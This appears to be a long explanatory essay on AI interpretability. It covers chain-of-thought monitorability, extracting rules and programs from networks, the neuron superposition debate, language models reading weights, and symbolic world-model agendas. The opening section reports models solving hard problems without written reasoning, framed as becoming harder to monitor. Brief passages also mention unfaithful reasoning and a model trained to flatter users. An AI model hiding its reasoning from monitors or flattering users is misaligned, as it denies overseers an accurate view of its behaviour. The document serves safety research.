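Reading a model's written reasoning also helps less if the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

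One of these changes is that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网科技), reports figures from AISI's mathematics test. With no written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The previous best model tested solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

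This undermines the argument that a model must write out its reasoning to solve hard problems. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything out may still write out its reasoning when allowed to, and that reasoning may be accurate. But a reader can no longer assume that the important steps are written down just because the problem was hard.

Models may get better at reasoning without writing even if no one aims for it. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies improve pretraining to make their models more capable in general, so the trend may be difficult to avoid.

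Later training can make the written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought for containing as much information as possible about the model's output. The method largely restored the usefulness of reasoning that other training had degraded, and it improved models that had not been degraded. An important limit is that text can predict an answer without giving its real cause. In the hint test, a careful argument for B would perfectly predict the answer even if it didn't mention the professor.

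Chains of thought are therefore useful evidence for inspection, but not a complete record. Each one also covers only a single answer. A flawless list of 255 moves shows how a model solved the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but a reader can't tell from it what the model would do with nine. The short program that Lawsen requested covers any number of disks, so a reader needs to check the method only once.

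## Can what a network has learned be rewritten as rules or code?

A language model can write a program for the Tower of Hanoi because people have already worked out the method and published it. Most of what neural networks learn has never been written down, so expressing it as rules or code requires extracting it from the network. Researchers have done this fully for small networks that learned simple procedures. For language models, they have readable descriptions of many parts and working replacements for some, but they disagree about how intertwined the rest is.

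### Rules from a trained network

The most direct approach is to run the network on many inputs and fit something readable to its answers. TREPAN, which Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed in the mid-1990s, builds a decision tree, a flow chart of questions that ends in an answer. An ordinary tree-building program has only the training examples, and after a few questions, too few are left in each branch to choose the next question well. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new examples and running the network on them. It first extends branches that many examples reach and where the tree still often disagrees with the network.

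The rate of agreement is called fidelity, and it isn't the same as accuracy. Suppose a network gives the right yes-or-no answer 95% of the time, and a tree gives the same answer as the network 95% of the time. The tree's accuracy can then be anywhere from 90%, if it disagrees with the network only where the network is right, to 100%, if it disagrees only where the network is wrong.

Letting the tree grow usually raises its fidelity, but eventually it becomes too large for anyone to follow. How soon this happens depends on the kinds of tests the tree can use. For example, describing a unit that switches on when at least five of ten symptoms are present takes 252 plain if-then rules, one for each set of five symptoms. TREPAN needs only one test, because it allows tests of the form "at least five of these ten are true". But even TREPAN's tests are poorly suited to some simple ideas. To determine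 whether an odd number of ten switches are on, a tree that checks one switch at a time needs 1,024 endings, whereas a program needs one line. A long extracted description may therefore mean that the network learned something complicated, or just that the researchers chose the wrong language to describe it.

The tree's questions also have to be about something meaningful. People would learn little about how the digit reader recognizes a 3 from a tree that checks whether pixel 391 is brighter than pixel 392.

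Rule sets and decision trees are still the most common results of this kind of research. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies from 2017 to mid-2025 that used symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. In 79 of them, researchers extracted symbols from a network after training. Work on extraction has leveled off since 2020, while hybrids designed to be readable from the start have become more common.

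### Finding a formula

Symbolic regression automates the search for a formula that fits a table of data. Johannes Kepler did this by hand, spending four years on measurements of Mars before he found that its orbit was an ellipse. Tegmark (2020), in *AI for physics & physics for AI*, explains that a computer can't try every formula because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length. With 15 symbols, there are about 760,000 strings of five symbols and 577 billion strings of ten. If a program could split a ten-symbol formula into halves and search for each separately, it would have only about 1.5 million strings to try.

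AI Feynman, a program by Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Tegmark, uses a neural network to find such splits. To find a formula for the gravitational force between two bodies, for example, the program first trains a network to predict the force from the masses and positions. The network can then estimate the force for combinations of values missing from the data, which lets the program run experiments before it has a formula. In one experiment, it adds the same amount to both bodies' x-coordinates. If the predicted force stays the same, only the difference between the two coordinates matters, and one variable can replace two.

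Another experiment tests whether the formula is a product of separate parts. If a function f(m, r) equals g(m) × h(r), then for any two values of each variable

f(m₁, r₁) × f(m₂, r₂) = f(m₁, r₂) × f(m₂, r₁)

Suppose the true formula is m/r², and we test masses of 2 and 6 at distances of 1 and 2. The left side is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the right side is 0.5 × 6 = 3, so the test succeeds and the program can look for g and h separately. It repeats such tests on each piece until the pieces are small enough to find by trying short formulas in order.

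AI Feynman found all 100 equations that its developers took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, while the best earlier program found 71. But the developers generated the data from those equations, so they knew that a short formula existed, which isn't guaranteed for data from street scenes or sentences.

In another project, Tegmark and Tailin Wu simulated a ball moving through four regions with different forces. An ordinary network predicted the ball's next position fairly well but did worse the further ahead it predicted. Tegmark and Wu then trained several networks at once and encouraged each to specialize. These networks identified the four regions without help, and a further step simplified what they had learned. In the region with gravity, the learned number multiplying the current position was 1.99999. The exact value is 2, because under constant gravity the next position is twice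 the current one, minus the previous one, plus a constant. The program replaces a learned number with a simpler one when this reduces the total number of bits needed to store the formula and its errors.

Tegmark reported that, across 100 simulated worlds, the resulting formulas were about a billion times as accurate as an ordinary network. They were more accurate because they didn't copy the network exactly. The network had only approximated a simple law, so an exact description of it would have kept a value such as 1.99999 instead of rounding it to 2.

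### From a small network to Python

In 2024, Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues published a method that turns a whole network into a Python program. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a short list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. To add two binary numbers, for example, the network reads one digit from each number at each step, starting on the right, and outputs one digit of the sum.

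The method begins by training a network that is as small as possible and rewriting its weights in a simpler but equivalent form. It then records the network's hidden state over many steps. The hidden state could take any value, but in a network that has learned to carry digits, the values can cluster around two points, which the method labels 1 for "carry" and 0 for "no carry". For tasks with more states, it looks for points on a regular grid and uses their grid coordinates as labels.

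Once the states have labels, the method can list everything the network does. If a and b are the two digits and c is the carry, there are only eight combinations, and each has one output digit and one new carry. A search for short formulas that reproduce this table could find

output = (a + b + c) mod 2

new carry = 1 if a + b + c is at least 2, otherwise 0

The last step is to put the formulas inside a Python loop.

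In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) described an early demonstration of this approach. A recurrent network learned binary addition, and an automatic procedure converted it into Python without being told the algorithm. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers far longer than any in the training data. The proof works because, in each column, the two input bits plus the incoming carry always equal the output bit plus twice the new carry, so if the total is right up to one column, it is also right up to the next.

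The proof covers only the Python program. The network's hidden state might drift away from its two usual points during a very long sum, and the network would then give a wrong answer where the program gives the right one. Tegmark called the demonstration a toy example and said a test on a wider range of tasks would follow.

The 2024 paper tested its method on 62 tasks that a recurrent network could learn, and the method produced a correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the programs directly, but the method solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't. The method doesn't need human-written code to learn from, so it could in principle find an algorithm that nobody has published.

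The conversion fails if any of its steps fails. A network may track a quantity that varies continuously, or arrange its states in a ring instead of a grid. There may be too many states to list, or no formula short enough for the search to find. These problems are likely to be worse in a language model, which has thousands of numbers in each vector and doesn't follow one simple algorithm.

### Programs for attention heads

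Researchers who study language models therefore tend to work on one component at a time. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) studied attention heads in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw information from, and these weights add up to 1. When processing "its" in "The dog chased its tail", a head might give "dog" a large weight. The weights for every pair of tokens form the head's attention pattern. A separate calculation determines what information the head copies.

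Hayes and colleagues recorded the attention patterns of four models on simple children's stories. For each attention head, they gave a language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, a summary of the strongest weights and asked it to write a Python function that would predict the head's whole pattern from the text alone. The function could use standard tools for identifying grammar. The researchers scored the function, showed the language model the best and worst predictions, and let it revise the code once. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in the four models, for about $150.

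The score divides the weight that two patterns share by the weight that either of them has:

overlap = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Here A is the real pattern and Â is the program's prediction. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all the weight on the first token. The overlap is 0.7 / (1 + 0.2 + 0.1), or about 54%, even though 70% of the weight is in the right place. By the same calculation, an overlap of 79% means about 88% of the weight is in the right place.

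The table gives the average overlap for the three models that, like most chatbots, attend only to earlier text. It also shows in which cases replacing heads with the programs damaged the model's predictions less than deleting those heads.

| Model | Attention heads | Average overlap | When programs did less damage than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 69% | At every level tested |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 74% | Only above about a quarter of heads |
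| Llama-3B | 672 | 79% | At every level tested |

An appendix to the paper gives lower averages for the two smaller models, 61% and 67%. The programs fit much worse for the fourth model, BERT, which attends to text in both directions.

For each head, these scores use the best-fitting program in the whole collection, which was rarely the one written for that head. A different program fit better for 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, where choosing from the whole collection raised the average overlap from 28% to 67%. Much of the success therefore came from having a large stock of common patterns, such as "attend to the first token", and finding the closest match, rather than from the language model's study of a particular head.

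The researchers also replaced heads in the models with the programs, starting with the best-fitting ones. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%, which would take it from 10 to 11.6. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, so the model depends on the patterns.

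But many of the heads that programs fit best do very little. They put most of their weight on the first token, and Hayes and colleagues think the model could do almost as well without them. They also found that programs can replace 30% to 40% of the heads without much harm to the models' scores on question-answering tests. But deleting heads did about as little harm as replacing them, until roughly half were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. When a model barely needs a head, its scores hold up whether or not the program describes the head well, so they are not evidence that it does. The better evidence comes from Llama-3B and from later replacements in the other two models, where programs clearly did better than deletion.

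The programs also replace only the attention patterns. The original network still computes what each head copies and everything in the layers between the heads, which contain most of a typical language model's weights.

### How tangled are the neurons?

Those layers consist mainly of neurons, units like the ones in the digit reader. If each neuron had one clear job, people could in principle list the jobs and trace how the neurons affect one another. But early studies found that many neurons seemed to have several unrelated jobs. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

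For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. The network can assign them the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle, so neither neuron stands for a single concept. To read a concept, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that concept's direction and adds the results. If only the second concept is present, the readings are about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and setting the negative ones to zero leaves only the second concept. If the first two concepts are present together, their readings are only about 0.5 each. The scheme therefore works best when concepts seldom occur together.

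If networks work like this, researchers have to separate their concepts before reading them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers then interpret the directions instead of the neurons. The reconstruction is only approximate, and even a perfect list of directions might not be enough. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that the connections between concepts would still have to share a limited space. Some connections would be large but useless, or even harmful, and a person reading the weights could easily mistake them for part of the algorithm.

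In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped discover some of the original examples of messy neurons, argued that the field had misread them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* attributes the messy neurons in the best-known image network to its design and to weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in networks being readable.

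On this account, most neurons that seem to have several functions started with one and gained related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its functions were unrelated.

The essay's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the new percentages a rough guide and warns that they depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included.

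In a companion Goodfire study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few specialized groups of neurons. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity in those groups, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. From a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. When it used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activity, it repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

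The first of these description tests is fairly easy because it uses random text. A description such as "mentions Colorado" would distinguish a passage about Denver from a recipe, but might fail on a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues argue that a neuron's strong activity serves a small number of purposes that a short description can cover. They don't claim that every neuron has one meaning, and they found some that have several.

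*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, is the most detailed published reply to the 92.2% figure. It notes that Goodfire's test left one group of neurons untouched because every token uses it. Counting that group, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. The post also reports how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a person tracing a single prediction would have more neurons to read in the largest model. The post doesn't test the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to do next.

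Other work supports part of Goodfire's case. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a book of the Bible. In both cases it made the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

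The two sides may also each be partly right, but about different parts of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the vector that carries information from layer to layer, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons. If so, individual neurons could be readable while the connections between them remained hard to follow, as Turner and colleagues fear.

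Neurons now seem much more readable than researchers believed in 2023, but most of the evidence is only weeks old, and all of these figures come from models with public weights. In another pseudonymous reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods would work on those companies' unpublished designs.

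### Reading and writing weights directly

If a network has too many neurons for people to read, a language model might be able to read them instead. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network and asked which game the network had learned. Without using any tools, GPT-6 Astra correctly named Breakout, in which a player moves a paddle to keep a ball in the air. In another experiment, it edited 0.016% of the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, which raised that model's score on a standard set of math problems from 7.9% to 48.1%.

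These results are impressive, but they are weaker evidence than the scores suggest that we can read what a network has learned. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the game network's inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". A three-line calculation turns its first layer into a map of the screen, on which the paddle appears as a line along the bottom. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, explains that the small language model often got stuck repeating itself, and that the edit stopped many of these loops. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. The edit therefore helped the model use the ability it already had, without adding any mathematical knowledge.

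Harder reading tasks had mixed results. According to Maier, Astra correctly identified the attention heads that copy earlier text in three small language models, without flagging any others. But it failed in all four attempts to pick out a model trained to flatter its users when it could see only the weights. Once it could also see attention patterns, it succeeded in all three comparisons, a result that guessing would produce one time in eight.

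Language models seem to be better at writing weights than at reading them. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 wrote code that set all 5,994 weights of a network for reading handwritten digits. The model could not use ordinary training, but after each attempt it could see which digits the network had confused. It started with hand-drawn templates of the digits and detectors for lines at four angles, and in two of the three runs it added detectors for loops. After 50 attempts, the three networks read between 88% and 91% of new digits correctly.

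This is the opposite of extraction, because the explicit design came first and the weights came from it. It also gives a rough idea of what gradient descent adds. The digit reader trained only on sums reached about 97%, making about a third as many mistakes as the best of these networks. It must have learned something that is missing from Claude's design and that no one has written down.

### Parts, replacements and complete accounts

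"Understanding a network" can mean several things. A description of a part, such as "this neuron responds to Colorado", helps predict some of what the part does. It can be correct and still leave out a lot, as Goodfire's simulations did when they repaired 73% of the damage. In a model with a million neurons, with two poles each, leaving 2% to 4% of the poles unexplained would mean that nobody understood 40,000 to 80,000 of them. Descriptions are also hard to combine, and even a full set wouldn't explain how the neurons work together to produce an answer.

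A working replacement has to do a part's job inside the model, which is a more demanding test. The best attention programs pass it, and so do the formulas that DISCOVER substituted for GPT-OSS's vectors. But a replacement can work without being readable, since a second neural network could imitate an attention head. Researchers also test it on only some inputs. Most of the perplexity figures for the attention programs, for example, come from the same kind of children's stories that the programs were based on.

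A complete account would let someone throw the network away and run the readable version, with a reason to trust it on inputs nobody has tried. The binary addition program is such an account, but no language model has anything close to one. The leading research teams are also less focused on producing one than they were. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down.

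## Is knowledge written in symbols easier to inspect?

Even if researchers could rewrite an entire language model as rules or code, people might not understand the result. In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that models built from logic or probability are no more interpretable than neural networks. *A new approach to interpretability* (2026), also posted on LessWrong, calls this the forum's standard objection to neurosymbolic methods. Wentworth was right that symbols have no built-in meaning, but a reader can still learn a good deal from a symbolic model's structure.

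### What the labels contribute

Wentworth's example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects how much it rains and how often people run their sprinklers. Rain and sprinklers make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The model's calculations don't use these words, so we can replace them without changing anything the model does, even though they make the diagram look like knowledge that anyone can check.

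| Original label | New label | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| Season | X1 | None in the diagram |
| Sprinkler | X2 | X1 |
| Rain | X3 | X1 |
| Wet sidewalk | X4 | X2 and X3 |
| Slippery sidewalk | X5 | X4 |

Someone who has only the new labels can still learn quite a lot from the diagram. If every variable is either true or false, the diagram needs only 11 probabilities (one for X1, two each for X2, X3 and X5, and four for X4), while a table of every combination would need 31. The reader can still tell that X5 depends on the other variables only through X4, so once they know X4, finding out X2 doesn't help them predict X5. They can also tell that forcing X4 to be true would affect X5 but not X1, X2 or X3. They can still make predictions, too. If X4 is true 40% of the time, and X5 is true 70% of the time when X4 is true and 10% when it isn't, then X5 is true 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 34% of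 the time.

Readers of the relabeled diagram can't tell what it is about. Wentworth points out that the same diagram could describe sleep. The season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, both of these affect how well someone sleeps, and sleep affects the next day's work. X5 could therefore be a dangerous sidewalk or a productive day.

Wentworth thinks the whole problem of interpretability is connecting the parts of a model to things in the world. On this view, showing that a variable named "tree" responds reliably to trees is the same problem as showing that a neuron does. The name may even do harm by making people think they have already solved the problem. The self-driving car's labels were readable, yet it reported a red light when it saw a pedestrian.

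How serious this problem is depends on where the labels come from. Commenters pointed out that "season" can come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, so those labels are about as trustworthy as their sources. The argument is much stronger for variables that a program must learn itself. Wentworth replied that a fair comparison has to include such variables, because nobody could hand-write a symbolic model that does everything a large neural network does.

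Another commenter, Alex Khripin, described a hand-written tree detector that looks for green pixels. Anyone who reads the code can tell that it will miss bare trees in winter, so Khripin would call it interpretable but unreliable. By Wentworth's definition it isn't interpretable as a tree detector, because it detects green. Khripin's usage seems more helpful for inspection, because people often inspect a system to find out when it will fail.

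### Size and structure

Other critics thought Wentworth had a point but had overstated it. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, imagined a task that requires N unlabeled numbers with deep learning and a much smaller number, M, with a probabilistic model. The probabilistic model is obviously easier to understand if M is 5 and N is 5,000, but people won't understand either one if M is a trillion and N is a quadrillion.

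One commenter argued that structure helps even when nobody knows what the variables mean. Discovering that a neural network was performing a standard kind of probabilistic inference on some enormous diagram would be a major advance, the commenter said, even if nobody understood the diagram, and people who build a probabilistic model know this much from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this argument. But engineers can also give neural networks more structure. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes networks in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. For simple behaviors, these networks contained small, understandable circuits that were sufficient to produce the behavior.

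A researcher in probabilistic programming offered some large symbolic models as counterexamples: the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for simulating light, and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. No single person understands everything in such a program, but a programmer can read and change one part of it. These examples refute the pseudonymous writer Gwern's suggestion that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful. They don't settle Byrnes's concern, because people wrote these programs, and Byrnes was thinking of a program that learns a model of the whole world, from the color of tires to the tricks that might work on a math problem. Byrnes doubted that such a program would stay readable at perhaps a billion times the size of today's small examples.

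Wentworth extended the argument to ordinary software, where variables often stop matching their names. A variable called "customers", for example, might also count closed accounts. The researcher in probabilistic programming hoped that language models could suggest good names for the parts of a learned program, as they already do for deliberately obscured code. This would save a lot of work, but someone would still have to check each name.

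*A new approach to interpretability* proposes a different check, verifying that a network behaves the same way as the symbolic program it was compiled from. This would show that the program accurately describes the network, but not that the program's "pedestrian" variable is true when there is a pedestrian in the road.

### Three kinds of understanding

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several things, which Lipton (2016) separates in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A post-hoc explanation gives useful information about an answer afterwards, without necessarily showing how the model reached it.

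| Model | Can a person work through it? | Does each part make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk diagram with labels | Yes | Yes, if the labels are right |
| Same diagram with X1 to X5 | Yes | No |
| Labeled diagram with a billion variables | No | Yes, if the labels are right |
| Neural network with a billion weights | No | Only some parts, so far |

Removing the labels makes the sidewalk model less decomposable but no harder to simulate. Wentworth was mostly writing about decomposability, while Byrnes's point about size mostly concerns simulatability, so they can both be right.

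Lipton concludes that rule lists and decision trees aren't automatically interpretable, and that a small neural network can be more transparent than a very long list of rules. A decision tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have more than a million paths. Someone challenging a refused loan needs to check only the 20 questions that led to the refusal, which might take a few minutes, but making sure that the tree never does anything dangerous may require examining every path.

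A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a model even when its variables are labelled correctly. Lipton notes that a model may link flu vaccination to either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on what other information it has. Suppose vaccination halves the risk, from 20% to 10% for old people and from 4% to 2% for young people. There are 1,000 people in each age group, and 80% of the old but only 20% of the young get vaccinated. Of the 1,000 vaccinated people, 80 old and 4 young people catch flu, or 84 in all. Of the 1,000 unvaccinated people, 40 old and 32 young people catch it, or 72 in all. A model without people's ages would therefore associate vaccination with more flu, and a reader who took that association for the vaccine's effect would be wrong.

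On the other hand, good labels can expose a mistake immediately. Lipton describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and assigned a lower risk to those with asthma. These patients did die less often in the data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed treatment most, they would have received less of the care that had lowered their risk. A doctor who sees "asthma lowers the risk" in a list of rules can object without simulating the model. This works because "asthma" comes from medical records, not from a variable the model learned.

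According to Lipton, people are interpretable only post hoc, from the explanations they give afterwards. Those explanations can be unreliable, as when the ball catchers confidently misdescribed their own gaze. Understanding also depends on the reader. A program that is clear to its author may mean nothing to the doctor who has to rely on it. *Position: Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) defines interpretability relative to a particular user and the kinds of model that user can think with.

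### A world model written in Python

Thane Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) proposes to build a readable model directly, without deciphering an existing network. An automatic process would take in a large amount of data and output a world model as code. Ruthenis compares reading the result to learning a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. That would be hard, but people already know how to do both.

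A person can hold only a few things in mind at once but can still understand an economy or a human body by dividing it into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. Ruthenis concludes from this that people can read their own world models, and that the world must have a structure that allows this. Every step in understanding the world can be "locally simple", meaning simple for someone who has understood the earlier steps.

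Ruthenis expects data compression to find this structure. Suppose 1,000 thermometers in a building each record the temperature as an 8-bit number, 8,000 bits in total. If all the readings are close to the average, a program can store the average once, in 8 bits, and each thermometer's difference from it in 3 bits. That takes 3,008 bits, plus a line of code to add the numbers. To save space, the program has to separate a general fact about the building from details about particular thermometers. Ruthenis thinks a powerful enough compressor would do the same at every level, from cells to organs to people to nations.

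Ruthenis would make the result readable by measuring its length in a language people know, such as Python. Python may be a poor language for describing the world, so the compressor could define a better one, but it would have to write the definition in Python. A definition that relied on a neural network would be long, because every weight would add to the length. If the world has a simple structure, a chain of short definitions should be shorter in total, and a person could follow it one definition at a time.

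Only the output has to be symbolic, and the learning could work in some other way. Ruthenis doesn't propose searching through programs to find the model, since it is hard to improve a program through small changes. There is some evidence that ordinary training can produce readable algorithms. Neuroexplicit's *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) reports extracting them automatically from some small networks.

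Compression also leaves out descriptive names and comments, because they take up space. The thermometer program would contain a number such as 21, and a reader would have to work out that this was a temperature. Ruthenis expects some trouble of this kind, which programmers call "code golf", and hopes that practical adjustments will fix it.

No algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data, so any real compressor would have to use a short program that may not be the shortest. It might then keep an opaque definition because it failed to find a clearer, shorter one.

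The agenda is still a plan. Ruthenis optimistically estimated that it would take three to five years and divided the work into three problems. The theory for the first, learning abstractions, is fairly well developed, partly thanks to research by Wentworth and David Lorell. Ruthenis had a concept but no formal theory for recognizing a familiar abstraction in new data, and only preliminary ideas for sorting raw data into suitable examples. These problems are circular because a system needs examples to learn an abstraction but needs the abstraction to recognize the examples.

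### Can experts read their own knowledge?

One commenter called the claim that people can read their own world models "very false" for most fields, because experienced people rely on knowledge they can't spell out, such as a scientist's sense of which research is worth doing. Ruthenis replied that every concept people can consciously reason with, such as "cat" or "tree", is readable knowledge, and that all of science and technology consists of such concepts. The commenter answered that science looks this way because scientists work collectively and can build only on what others have explained to them, but that the individual steps often come from intuitions nobody can explain.

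The research on catchers and chess masters supports the commenter. Ruthenis is probably right that a superhuman world model would be very valuable if people understood it as well as they understand their own conscious knowledge, but this doesn't show that the rest of an expert's skill could be made that easy to understand. The commenter guessed, with "huge uncertainty", that a model this readable would be about four GPT generations behind an unreadable one in usefulness.

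Byrnes objected that there is no end to what a model could learn. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts could discover more about them than anyone has ever known, so a learner needs goals to decide what to learn. Ruthenis answered that people could choose the training data, and that a model doesn't have to store every idea in advance. Most people have never thought about a triangular lightbulb but can easily imagine one by combining two concepts they already have.

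### Must a good predictor be complicated?

Another objection to the agenda comes from Shane Legg's 2006 proof that powerful predictors can't be simple. His paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.

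For every predictor, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. We generate it by repeatedly running the predictor and writing down the opposite of its prediction. For example, if a predictor guesses 0 at first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the simple sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on defeats it. In general, the program that generates the defeating sequence contains the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

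Now suppose that a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It can't learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than n. Since the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p,

K(p) > n − c

Here K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions as p, and c is a constant that covers the extra instructions. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly longer than n bits is enough. To learn every sequence that a one-megabyte program can generate, a predictor therefore has to be about a megabyte, roughly the text of a long novel.

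The theorem is a weaker argument against readable AI than it sounds, because it covers sequences that no real computer could produce. Legg proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose first n digits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. For the first 100 digits, that allows more than 10³⁰ steps. But this predictor tries every program of up to n bits, so it would be far too slow to be practical. Legg adds that similar results hold for measures of complexity that include computing time, which means that a powerful predictor can be short only if it is slow.

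Ruthenis replied that something complex can still be well organized. Wikipedia is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, but people can use it because they can go straight to the article they need. This is a good answer to the theorem, which limits how short a predictor can be but not how well organized it can be. However, it doesn't show that a learned world model would be organized like Wikipedia, which people wrote for other people to read.

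Simple parts can also behave in complicated ways. For example, one rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Repeating the rule takes 8 steps to reach 1 from 6, but 111 steps from 27. Anyone can read the rule, but mathematicians spent decades trying and failing to prove that every starting number leads to 1. Unlike an encyclopedia article, a world model has to run, and reading its code may not be enough to predict its output.

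Legg's other main result is that predictors for sufficiently complex sequences exist, but a given proof system cannot identify them. Suppose we want a predictor that can learn every sequence of up to a million bits of complexity, together with a proof that it can. We could write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one, then prints the predictor. This program would be short, because it needs only the rules of proof and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits to write. The predictor would then also have a short description, as the output of that program, but the theorem requires its description to be about a million bits long. So the search can never succeed, and the system contains no such proof. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of proof system this limit applies from around 1,000 bits of complexity, the size of 125 characters of text.

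Legg concluded that beyond some point, people would have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. But his result rules out proofs of only one very broad claim, that a program can learn every sequence up to some high complexity. It leaves open proofs of narrower claims about a complex program, such as that it adds binary numbers correctly or never sends a command outside a permitted range.

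## What would a safe system with inspectable knowledge require?

A car's brakes are a good test of how far narrow proofs can go. Suppose a neural network has learned from thousands of test drives when to brake for something in the road, and engineers have managed to rewrite what it learned as a single rule. (The example is fictional and the physics is simplified.) Ten times a second, a computer reads the car's speed v, in meters per second, and the distance d to the nearest obstacle, in meters. It applies the brakes fully if

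d ≤ 3 + 0.6v + v²/16

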